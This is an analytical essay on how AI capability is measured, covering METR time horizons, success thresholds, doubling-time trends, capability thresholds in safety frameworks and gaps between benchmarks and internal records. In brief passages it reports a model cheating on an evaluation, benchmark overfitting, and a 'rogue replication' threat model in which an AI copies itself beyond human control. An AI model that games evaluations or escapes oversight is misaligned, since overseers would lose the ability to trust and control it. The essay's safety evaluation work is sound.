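People don't succeed 99% of the time on these tasks either. In the original study, they succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at the longer tasks. Many gave up or failed for reasons unrelated to their ability, so the result doesn't show that people are only as reliable as an AI at its 50% horizon. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a competent person would nearly always succeed.

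### What a 50% success rate hides

GPT-5's results varied from run to run on only about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon. It either always solved or never solved each of the others, so a 50% success rate does not mean that it had an even chance on every task.

Such a model is more useful if its user can tell these groups apart. A company that has learned from experience which jobs GPT-5 always gets right could give it those jobs with little supervision, even if they take a person three hours. Without that experience, a company would have to treat every job as one the model might fail. Retries would help both companies only on tasks where the model's results vary.

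Raising the success threshold to 80% limits the AI to shorter tasks, but there may still be kinds of short task that it always fails. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a resource that the AI could use up. Each additional kind lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict. The type of work matters even more. METR reports that time horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. Someone who wants reliable results may therefore gain more by choosing the right kinds of task than by choosing shorter ones.

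### Which threshold suits which question

METR's choice of 50% makes statistical sense, because tasks that an AI passes about half the time give the most information about where its curve lies. For someone deciding whether to use the AI, the right threshold depends on how bad a failure would be.

Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to do a task and 6 minutes to check an AI's attempt at it. If the attempt is bad, the programmer throws it away and does the task by hand. Trying the AI first takes 6 minutes of checking and saves 60 minutes of work whenever the attempt succeeds, so it saves time on average at any success rate above 10%. If checking takes 45 minutes, the AI has to succeed more than 75% of the time. In general, the break-even success rate is the time it takes to check the work divided by the time it takes to do it. This assumes that the check catches every failure and that the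 AI costs little to run. In the original study, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost for the same task, assuming the pay of an average mid-level Google engineer.

For example, maintainers of METR's own software took an average of 3.5 minutes to check an attempted fix. If they could make the fix themselves in 20 minutes, an AI would be worth trying at a success rate of about 18%. If the fix would take them five minutes, the AI would need a success rate of about 70%, or somewhat less if easy fixes are also quicker to check. So a horizon at 50% or even lower can be right for work that is slow to do and quick to check.

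The calculation changes if nobody checks the work. Suppose each success saves a company $100 and each unnoticed failure costs it $100. The company breaks even at a success rate of 50%. If an unnoticed failure costs $10,000, the break-even rate rises to 99%. METR says that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes in it are serious and hard to spot. It also warns that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, because an AI that fails less often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to sort out.

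For a dangerous ability, even a low success rate may be too high. An attacker whose AI has a 1% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt has about a 95% chance of getting in at least once in 300 attempts. If the harm is large enough, even a small chance of success on a single attempt matters. Someone assessing such a hazard would want to know the 10% or 1% horizon, which is much longer than the 50% horizon and hard to measure. GPT-5's extrapolated 10% horizon of 34 hours is longer than any task in METR's test, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

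METR has nevertheless used 50% horizons as evidence about safety. In late 2025, it judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed a low risk of automating AI research or of "rogue replication", in which an AI copies itself and operates outside human control. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The top of that range matters most because underestimating the model would be the more serious mistake. A 50% horizon doesn't show how often a model succeeds at much longer tasks, so it couldn't have justified that judgment alone. METR also relied on its finding that the model was only a small step beyond GPT-5.

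### How much evidence is enough

How much evidence someone needs before accepting a claim also depends on how serious a mistake would be. The philosopher Richard Rudner made this argument in "The Scientist *Qua* Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953). Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, given the consequences of being wrong. For example, we should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

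Heather Douglas extended the argument in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000) to decisions that scientists make before they reach a conclusion. One of Douglas's examples is research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists had to decide whether slides of rat liver showed tumours, and experts disagreed about the same slides. A pathologist who counts borderline cases as tumours will miss fewer real cancers but raise more false alarms than one who leaves them out.

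AI evaluators face the same kind of choice when they classify a model's runs. Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as failure could lead people to underestimate a dangerous model, and counting it as success could cause a false alarm.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in "Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses" (1956), denying that scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses. He argued that they can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who will act on it. This helps because a single hypothesis can matter to many decisions, and a mistake does more harm in some than in others. A 97% chance that an AI will repair a fault correctly might satisfy the owner of a hobby website but not a hospital. If an evaluator only declares the AI "reliable", the hospital may be misled, whereas both can use the 97% figure. METR does something similar by publishing its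 data and fitted curves, which let readers choose their own success rate.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 97% has still accepted the claim that 97% is the right figure. Jeffrey thought that a person can be 97% confident in something without accepting a further hypothesis about their confidence.

Jeffrey's proposal works well for the last step, where someone compares a probability with a threshold. It has more trouble with Douglas's examples, because the probability itself depends on how people classified the slides or the runs, and they can't report a separate probability for every small judgement. But they can show how the result changes when the most important judgements are made differently. METR did this for Sol by publishing an estimate for each way of treating the cheating.

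### Capability thresholds in safety frameworks

Many leading AI developers have published safety frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards once their models reach certain levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. A threshold is usually a description of what a model can do, such as give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, rather than a test score. The developer therefore has to judge from test results whether a model fits the description, and decide how sure it needs to be.

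Anthropic has one threshold for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one.

If the company wrongly concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, it pays for unnecessary safeguards and may refuse legitimate requests from biologists. If it wrongly concludes that the model hasn't crossed it, people could die. Suppose that missing a crossing would do 200 times as much harm as adding the safeguards, and that the safeguards would prevent all of that harm. The company should then add them if there is more than a 0.5% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, so being 95% sure that it hasn't would not justify leaving them out.

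"Has not crossed" could therefore mean "probably hasn't" or "almost certainly hasn't", and with stakes like these only the second would justify doing without the safeguards. The decision also depends on whether a company has to show that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. It explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it could no longer clearly rule out the risk. A company that waited for proof of danger could have seen the same test results and not added the protections.

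Following Jeffrey, a company could publish its probability that a model has crossed the threshold, say 3%, and let others judge whether that is acceptable, although under a voluntary framework the company would still make the decision. Publishing the probability would be useful because a company earns money from releasing a model but would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster, so it may be satisfied with weaker evidence than the public would want. But this figure would be largely a matter of judgement. Testers can't safely check whether a model could help create a new weapon, so they use harmless substitute tasks and have to guess how well these represent the real task. Statistical tests also require judgement, because a result of "no significant difference", such as the one Hong and colleagues (2026) obtained when novices used AI in a biology laboratory, can be consistent with an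 effect large enough to matter.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in ability in advance. These views are consistent, because a correct verdict on one model doesn't show that the tests would give enough warning of a more dangerous one.

Suppose each new model usually gains 5 points on a test of biological skill, and real danger begins at 80. A company that starts preparing stronger safeguards once a model reaches 65 would normally have about three releases to finish them. If one model jumps from 64 to 85, the company has no warning. A good test would still reveal the danger before release, but by then the model would exist, and someone could steal it or misuse it inside the company. Lowering the trigger to 50 would protect against a jump of that size,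 but the company would be paying for safeguards several releases earlier, perhaps for models that turn out to be harmless. How far to lower the trigger depends on how likely such jumps are and on how the cost of early safeguards compares with the harm from late ones.

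## Reading a trend

A threshold is used to judge one model's result, whereas claims that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down compare the size of improvements across many models over time. Saying that this year's gain was larger than last year's requires a scale on which equal differences in score represent equal gains in capability.

### Scores that only rank

Few tests provide such a scale. Imagine five releases of an AI system, and tasks sorted into five levels of difficulty. The first release can do every task at level 1 and nothing harder, the second can do every task at levels 1 and 2, and so on up to the fifth, which can do them all. Three evaluators each build a test of 100 tasks from the same pool, but take different numbers from each level.

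| Tasks taken from levels 1 to 5 | Scores of the five releases | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20%, 40%, 60%, 80%, 100% | Steady |
| 5, 10, 20, 30, 35 | 5%, 15%, 35%, 65%, 100% | Speeding up |
| 35, 30, 20, 10, 5 | 35%, 65%, 85%, 95%, 100% | Slowing down |

All three tests rank the releases correctly, but they show different rates of progress because scores rise fastest at the levels where the evaluator put the most tasks. The test with equal numbers of tasks at each level isn't neutral either, since nothing in the data shows that the step from level 1 to level 2 is as large as the step from level 4 to level 5. If whoever sorted the tasks had split level 4 in two, the trend would not have looked steady.

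Statisticians call a scale ordinal if it only ranks things, and interval if equal steps on it represent equal amounts, as degrees Celsius do. In August 2026 Gregory Lewis argued, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, that nobody has an interval scale for AI capability. A higher score on a sensible test usually means a better model, so rankings are fairly safe. But an extra point can mean either a trivial or an enormous gain in what people care about. For example, an AI's progress from never making scientific breakthroughs to making them occasionally would matter far more than any later rise in its success rate. Lewis concludes that we can't use such scores to judge how fast AI is progressing or whether its progress is stalling.

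The argument works against claims made without a stated scale. "AI progress has doubled in speed" has no definite meaning until someone says what they are measuring. But "the number of tasks per failure doubled in six months", from the earlier example of three releases, is definite, and a company that pays for every failure has a practical reason to use that scale. Agreement between scales is also some evidence of a real change. An oddly packed test can bend a curve, but odd packing is a less likely explanation if the curves from several tests built in different ways all bend upwards at about the same time.

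### Two ways to build a scale

One response is to use a scale from outside the test. METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time, using the fitted curve described under thresholds. Hours are equal units, and most readers have some idea of what a person can do in an afternoon. But doubling the time a task takes a person may not add the same amount of difficulty for an AI at every task length.

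The other response is to combine many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that a benchmark can only compare models in the middle of its range, because the weakest all score 0% and the strongest saturate it. Models now pass through the middle too quickly for any single benchmark to show whether progress is speeding up. The paper therefore combines benchmarks using an item-response model, which treats each benchmark rather like a question in a long exam. The result is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

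Such a model gives each AI a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*. A common form for the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where *a* reflects how sharply scores rise around the benchmark's difficulty. An AI whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

This example of stitching uses invented numbers and sets *a* to 1. Model A scores 50% on an old test. Model B scores 88% on the old test but 27% on a harder new one, where model C scores 73%. Nobody ran A on the new test or C on the old one. The formula puts B two units above A, the new test one unit above B, and C one unit above the new test. The steps from A to B and from B to C are therefore equal, at two units each. The formula also predicts that A would score about 5% on the new test, which someone could check by running it.

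The equal steps come partly from the formula. Another statistician could stretch the upper part of the capability scale and adjust the curve so that it predicts exactly the same scores. Both versions would fit the data equally well, but one might show steady progress and the other acceleration. So although the ECI solves the problem of benchmark saturation, it doesn't fully answer Lewis. Its units also have no everyday meaning. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a tradeoff of combining so many benchmarks, since the time horizon has easily understood units but needs a human completion time for every task.

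Progress appears to have sped up in 2024 on both scales. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability, including the ECI, and found a clear acceleration in several of them at about the time developers released the first reasoning models. The essay *METR Time Horizons* compares the ECI with METR's series and finds that progress on both became roughly twice as fast. This agreement is evidence of a real change, but the measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can therefore use reinforcement learning most easily. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

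### What changed in METR's doubling times

METR plots time horizons against release dates on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling has the same height, so a constant doubling time makes a straight line. "Speeding up" can mean that the horizon gains more hours in each period or that its doubling time gets shorter. A horizon that goes from one hour to two, four and eight at equal intervals speeds up only in the first sense. METR found that exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time, fitted models from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a curve that grows faster than exponentially. Showing that METR's trend has accelerated therefore requires evidence that the doubling time fell.

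METR's published estimates of the doubling time fell from about 7 months in March 2025 to 4.3 months in January 2026 and 3.6 months in November 2026. Over a year, those rates would multiply the horizon by about 3.3, 7 and 10. But the January figure covers only models released since 2023, while the March 2025 figure goes back to 2019, and METR changed its tasks between the two estimates.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January release, gives enough detail to separate these effects. Doubling times are in days:

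| Models included | Old suite, 170 tasks | New suite, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 (with old estimates for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

On the old suite, starting in 2023 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time from 196 days to 165. Switching to the new suite then cuts it to 131. When the changes are made in that order, the later start and the new tasks each account for about half of the apparent speed-up. Over the whole period from 2019, the two suites give the same doubling time.

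The new suite made the line steeper because it lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and the number that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The gap between the same two models therefore grew from four doublings to nearly six, which shortened the doubling time from about five months to about three and a half. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so measure a slightly different trend.

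Comparisons within a column of the table are better evidence about AI itself, because the suite stays the same from row to row. In both columns, the doubling time is much shorter for models released since 2024 than for those released since 2023. A real acceleration would produce this pattern, but the pattern rests on few models, and one more release can shift it. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 and 185 for 2024, compared with 210 historically, and described progress as somewhat but not much faster than before. Three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of nearly five hours on the old suite, about twice GPT-5's.

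The latest drop, from 4.3 months to 3.6, is much weaker evidence of a further speed-up. The new figure, about 110 days, falls within METR's 95% confidence interval for the January figure, which ran from 107 to 161 days. METR had also changed the suite again. According to Newsroom America, the November version adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. The same article mixes up the figures, giving four months as the doubling time on METR's original chart.

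Extending any of these lines into the future assumes that whatever drove the growth will continue. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the fast pace came from developers rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, and predicts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once that spending makes up a large share of the total. It also acknowledges that AI tools could instead speed up research and make the line steeper. The fit to past models can't show which will happen.

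### When models outgrow the test

By early 2026, the best models were nearing the limit of what METR's task suite could measure. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is more than twice as long as METR's longest task.

The interval is lopsided because the suite had plenty of shorter tasks and few long ones. Success on the shorter tasks rules out a horizon much below five hours. To rule out a horizon of 60 hours, METR would have needed many tasks long enough for the model to fail. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) counts 19 software tasks estimated at more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Adding long tasks reduces this uncertainty. When METR enlarged its suite in January, the upper limit for Opus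 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos to the chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite. A point above 16 hours shows that a model is very capable at these tasks, but its height is a poor measure of how much the model improves on the previous one, which is what readers need to know to judge the trend.

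In a February discussion of *METR Time Horizons*, readers noticed another reason for caution. One commenter pointed out that Opus 4.6 looked like a large jump at the 50% threshold but was roughly on a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 at the 80% threshold. The two series had previously moved together, so the sudden gap suggests that noise may have inflated the recent 50% estimates. Commenters reported that some METR staff shared this view.

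Cotra took the result seriously without trusting the exact number. In January 2026, Cotra had forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. After Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours, because a model that already solved most of the day-long tasks at least sometimes was unlikely to be stuck on them ten months later. That inference depends only on how the models rank and which tasks they solved, so most doubts about the scale don't affect it.

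Cotra also doubts that human time remains a good measure of difficulty for very long tasks. Someone debugging a program for an hour has to keep the whole problem in mind, and several people could not usefully share the work. A project that takes one person a month is easier to divide, and a project of several years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. METR makes a similar distinction, counting a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If most year-long projects are collections of week-long tasks, an AI that can do the week-long tasks and coordinate the pieces might move from weeks to years quite suddenly. The chart would then show an enormous jump even if the AI had improved only modestly. Cotra expects dividing projects this way to work only partly, because splitting a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

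### Equal multiples, unequal gains

Human time turns out to be an uneven scale even for short tasks. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by a fixed amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. With the same symbols as before, their version is

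log(p/(1−p)) = α − β·f(log₂(t))

where *f* can bend but can never go down as tasks get longer. All 26 AIs share the same *f* and the same β, so *f* works as a conversion table from human time to difficulty for an AI.

The curve is close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

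A more flexible curve will always fit the data it was built from at least as well as a less flexible one, so Nguyen and Fithian tested their spline on tasks that weren't used to fit it. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the spline to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this for each group. They compared the predictions with those from a version of METR's formula in which all AIs share one slope, which does slightly better than METR's original. The spline was more accurate on all 12 of their measures.

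They also built a fuller version, which lets a task be harder or easier than its length suggests and accounts for the fact that repeat runs tend to agree. Of the sets of repeated attempts, 83% were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. An evaluator therefore learns much less from an AI's eighth attempt at a task than from its first attempt at a new one. The fuller version also beat the baseline on all 12 measures.

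Most of the improvement comes from six AIs from roughly the GPT-4 era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their horizons moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. The straight and curved versions nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, so the flat stretch is no reason to doubt the recent estimates in particular. It does affect how people should read the history, because a small gain in ability could produce a large jump in the time horizon as models crossed the range from 2 to 30 minutes.

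Nguyen and Fithian suggest a different reading of METR's chart, though they don't dispute the exponential growth it shows. Their model gives each AI an overall ability, the α in the formula, which they can plot without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities match METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good picture of ability on this collection of tasks, even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

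The shape of the curve beyond 30 hours is unknown. If the next stretch is flat, horizons could rise sharply with little gain in ability, and if it is steep, real progress could look like a slowdown. A straight-line fit wouldn't reveal either effect, so Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing the conversion curve alongside the horizons.

### Errors in the human times

METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exactly known, though it may come from a few people or from a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) carries the uncertainty in those times through the whole analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by between 28% and 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move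 them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The logarithmic axis explains the difference. If every human time is half as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the whole line shifts without changing its slope. The claim that a model "does eight hours of work" could therefore be wrong by a factor of two even if the claim that horizons double every four months is right.

An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. For example, suppose the best model's horizon goes from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings, or one every four months. If METR gave its longest tasks to unusually fast people, and typical professionals would need 32 hours instead of 16, the same results would show five doublings, or one every 3.2 months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias and asked METR for the data needed to do so. The finding that the doubling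 time is robust therefore covers random errors and errors that affect short and long tasks alike, but not yet this one.

### Other kinds of work

On METR's software tasks, how long a human takes strongly predicts whether an AI succeeds. But Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies that found weak relationships for other kinds of tasks. One, by METR, used questions about videos, and the other, by Mertens and colleagues (2026), used a broad range of tasks from ordinary jobs.

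Where the relationship between human time and success is weak, a time horizon becomes almost meaningless. For GPT-5 the slope β was about 0.56, so a model that improves from 45% to 55% on tasks of a given length multiplies its time horizon by about 1.6. In a domain where human time hardly matters, β might be 0.05, so that doubling the length of a task lowers the success rate only from 50% to about 49%. The same 10-point improvement would then multiply the horizon by about 260. A journalist could report that AI had gone from one-minute tasks to four-hour tasks, when its success rate on tasks of a given length had risen only from 45% to 55%.

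METR reports that horizons in other domains have also grown exponentially, at similar rates but from very different levels. It expects horizons to span several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. The similar rates make it less likely that the software trend is specific to one task suite, but the levels differ too much for a software horizon to be read as a horizon for work in general. Nguyen and Fithian add that in some domains, such as robotics, another property of a task may predict its difficulty better than the time it takes a person.

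### Did AI speed up its own development?

In late 2026, two assessments of leading developers seemed to disagree about whether AI progress was accelerating. One was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The other was Google DeepMind's account of its own progress, which Decrypt covered in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

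| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Who assessed it | METR, with access to internal data | The company itself |
| Index | AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI | The company's own capability index |
| Recent period | Since October 2025 | Up to October 2026 |
| Baseline | Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025 | The index's earlier trend |
| Result | 1.9 times as fast | A steady rise, with no significant speed-up |
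| Main explanation offered | Probably AI, for most of the speed-up | For one model above the trend, more computing power and organisational investment |

Both claims can be true, since they concern different companies. They also use different indexes, and a rise that looks steady on one index can look like an acceleration on another, as in the example of the stretched capability scale. Comparing "1.9 times" with "steady" therefore doesn't show how far apart the companies are. Plotting both companies' models on one index, such as Epoch AI's, would be a fairer comparison.

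METR's figure is uncertain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its methods. At 1.1, progress would have barely accelerated. METR concluded overall that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

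The baseline matters as much as the recent data, because a ratio of two speeds can be high if the recent one is fast or the earlier one was slow. METR warned that Anthropic's comparatively slow past growth may have raised the estimate. But starting the baseline in March 2024 leaves out the years before reasoning models. If Anthropic's progress in those years was as slow as the industry's, a longer baseline would have made the acceleration look larger. METR also noted that Anthropic's models might be overfitted to the benchmarks in the index, meaning they had improved more at those tests than at the abilities the tests are meant to measure.

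A faster rise on the index doesn't show what caused it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute and thought that other factors unrelated to AI probably contributed in late 2025. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, with substantial uncertainty and without decisive evidence. Taken literally, that estimate implies that progress would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help and twice the old pace with it. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's role. Some estimates in informal polls ran as high as 12 times, but METR gave those little weight because the staff had hardly deliberated over them. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't easily check its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

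The estimate matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already met it. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is compatible with both views. The index also covers only tasks with checkable answers, while the policy refers to overall progress. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but a single ratio between two periods can't show whether the pace will keep rising.

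Google DeepMind's report raises a similar question about causes. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview that The News International covered in late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. This could be true even if the trend is steady. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a lab could need increasing help from AI to keep the same pace. A straight line on an index shows that the total effect of all the inputs hasn't changed much, but AI's share of that effect could still be large.

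### Perplexity as a common yardstick

One way to compare companies would be to have them all publish the same number, such as the perplexity figure that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed as a basis for common limits. Perplexity has some appeal as a vertical axis because an evaluator can calculate it for any language model on any text, without a human baseline or agreement on what counts as a correct answer.

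To calculate perplexity, the evaluator takes the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each fragment of text that came next, averages the logarithms and removes the minus sign. The result is the loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options. At 50% the perplexity is 2.

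Equal steps in loss don't mean equal gains in capability, even though the numbers are exact. Suppose a text has 1,000 fragments, and only ten depend on solving a hard problem. A model that learns to solve the problem, raising the probability it gives those ten from 10% to 90%, lowers its loss by about 0.022. A model that gets slightly better at guessing ordinary words, raising the probability it gives every fragment from 50% to about 51%, lowers its loss by the same amount. The choice of text affects the trend just as the choice of tasks did in the invented tests.

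Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected that perplexity is easy to game. A limit would also reverse the usual incentive, because a company that wanted to keep developing would benefit from a score that understated its model's ability. It might, for instance, train less on the kind of text used for the measurement and make up the difference elsewhere.

Kaplan's other main objection, that perplexity doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, is especially serious for the trend since 2024, because the acceleration Epoch AI found coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning. A chart of perplexity would have shown no progress between GPT-4o and o1.

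## When benchmarks and real work disagree

Measurements of AI capabilities at a given moment can also differ. In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam compared two time horizons at an 80% success rate, one from OpenAI's records of work that its researchers had handed to AI and the other estimated from benchmarks. The benchmark estimate was 33 times as long. It helps to find out how much of such a gap comes from differences in method before deciding that one of the numbers must be wrong.

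### A procedure for comparing two results

An analyst can start by listing every difference between the two measurements under the five choices covered so far: tasks, test conditions, scoring, threshold and population (which AI systems took the test, and which people supplied the comparison). The next step is to work out whether each difference would widen or narrow the gap, and roughly by how much. The analyst can then look for data in which only that difference varies. METR's study of test-passing code provides such data for scoring, because maintainers and automatic tests judged the same code.

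When comparing a benchmark with real work, it is easy to overlook whether each difference between them should raise or lower the AI's score. Suppose an AI completes 80% of the tasks in a benchmark but only 40% of a company's tasks. If the company's tasks are harder, that helps explain the gap. If the company's staff also gave the AI hints, the gap is more puzzling, because hints should have raised the company's figure.

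Two numbers can share a unit without being comparable. METR estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, which doesn't contradict its much longer horizon for software tasks.

### Where the two horizons came from

Between March and October, the share of delegated research tasks that AI agents at OpenAI finished without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI released these results on 18 November in *Research acceleration* (2026), and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises them.

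OpenAI had described its method in a September report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If those made up a fifth of all tasks, a reported success rate of 46% could mean a true rate as low as 37%, if they all failed, or as high as 57%, if they all succeeded.

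Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted OpenAI's data and data from the document Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model into time horizons at 80% success. Naam's ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Finding the benchmark horizons took more steps, because METR has measured time horizons for only some models. Many more have a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so an analyst can take the models that have both, fit a line relating the ECI to the logarithm of the time horizon, and use it to estimate horizons for the rest. Naam used such estimates in two ways. Comparing each company's records with estimates for its own models gave ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, which implies benchmark horizons of a little over six hours if the internal horizons were the same 12 and 9 minutes. Using the best model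 available on 1 September gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, and ratios of 133 and 177. These ratios are about four times as large because they compare one company's records with another company's model.

Converting ECI scores to time horizons adds error. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If time horizons double every four months, each doubling corresponds to about five points. Epoch AI's 90% interval for one of those early models, o1-mini, is about five points wide, so the horizons at its two ends would differ by a factor of two. The 26.7-hour figure is also well above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. But an error of a factor of two couldn't explain a ratio of 33.

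### What could explain a 33-fold gap

Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite, whose tasks are easier and simpler to check. The disagreement is about how large this gap is and what it means.

| | Benchmark estimate | OpenAI's records | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Self-contained, mostly software | Research work that staff chose to delegate | Messier work widens it; delegating only suitable work narrows it |
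| Conditions | No human help | No human help | Little |
| Scoring | Mostly automatic | An AI classifier, with uncertain cases left out | Could go either way |
| Threshold | 80% | 80% | Wider than at 50% |
| Human times | Mostly from outsiders, some estimated | All estimated | Wider if the estimates assume an insider |

The threshold matters even though both sides used the same one. We can roughly repeat METR's calculation using OpenAI's success rates for two groups of tasks, if we assign each group the geometric midpoint of its range of task lengths (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

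| OpenAI's internal horizon | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| At 80% success (extrapolated) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The October figure for 80% success is close to Naam's 12 minutes, and its slow growth agrees with Naam's observation that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast. But at 50% success, the same records give a doubling time of about five months, close to METR's published 4.3 months. The gap between the benchmark and internal horizons is also smaller at 50%. Horizons on METR's tasks were four to six times as long at 50% as at 80%, so the benchmark estimate of six and a half hours would become 26 to 40 hours. That is 12 to 18 times OpenAI's internal figure, compared with 33 times at 80%.

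#### Impossible tasks

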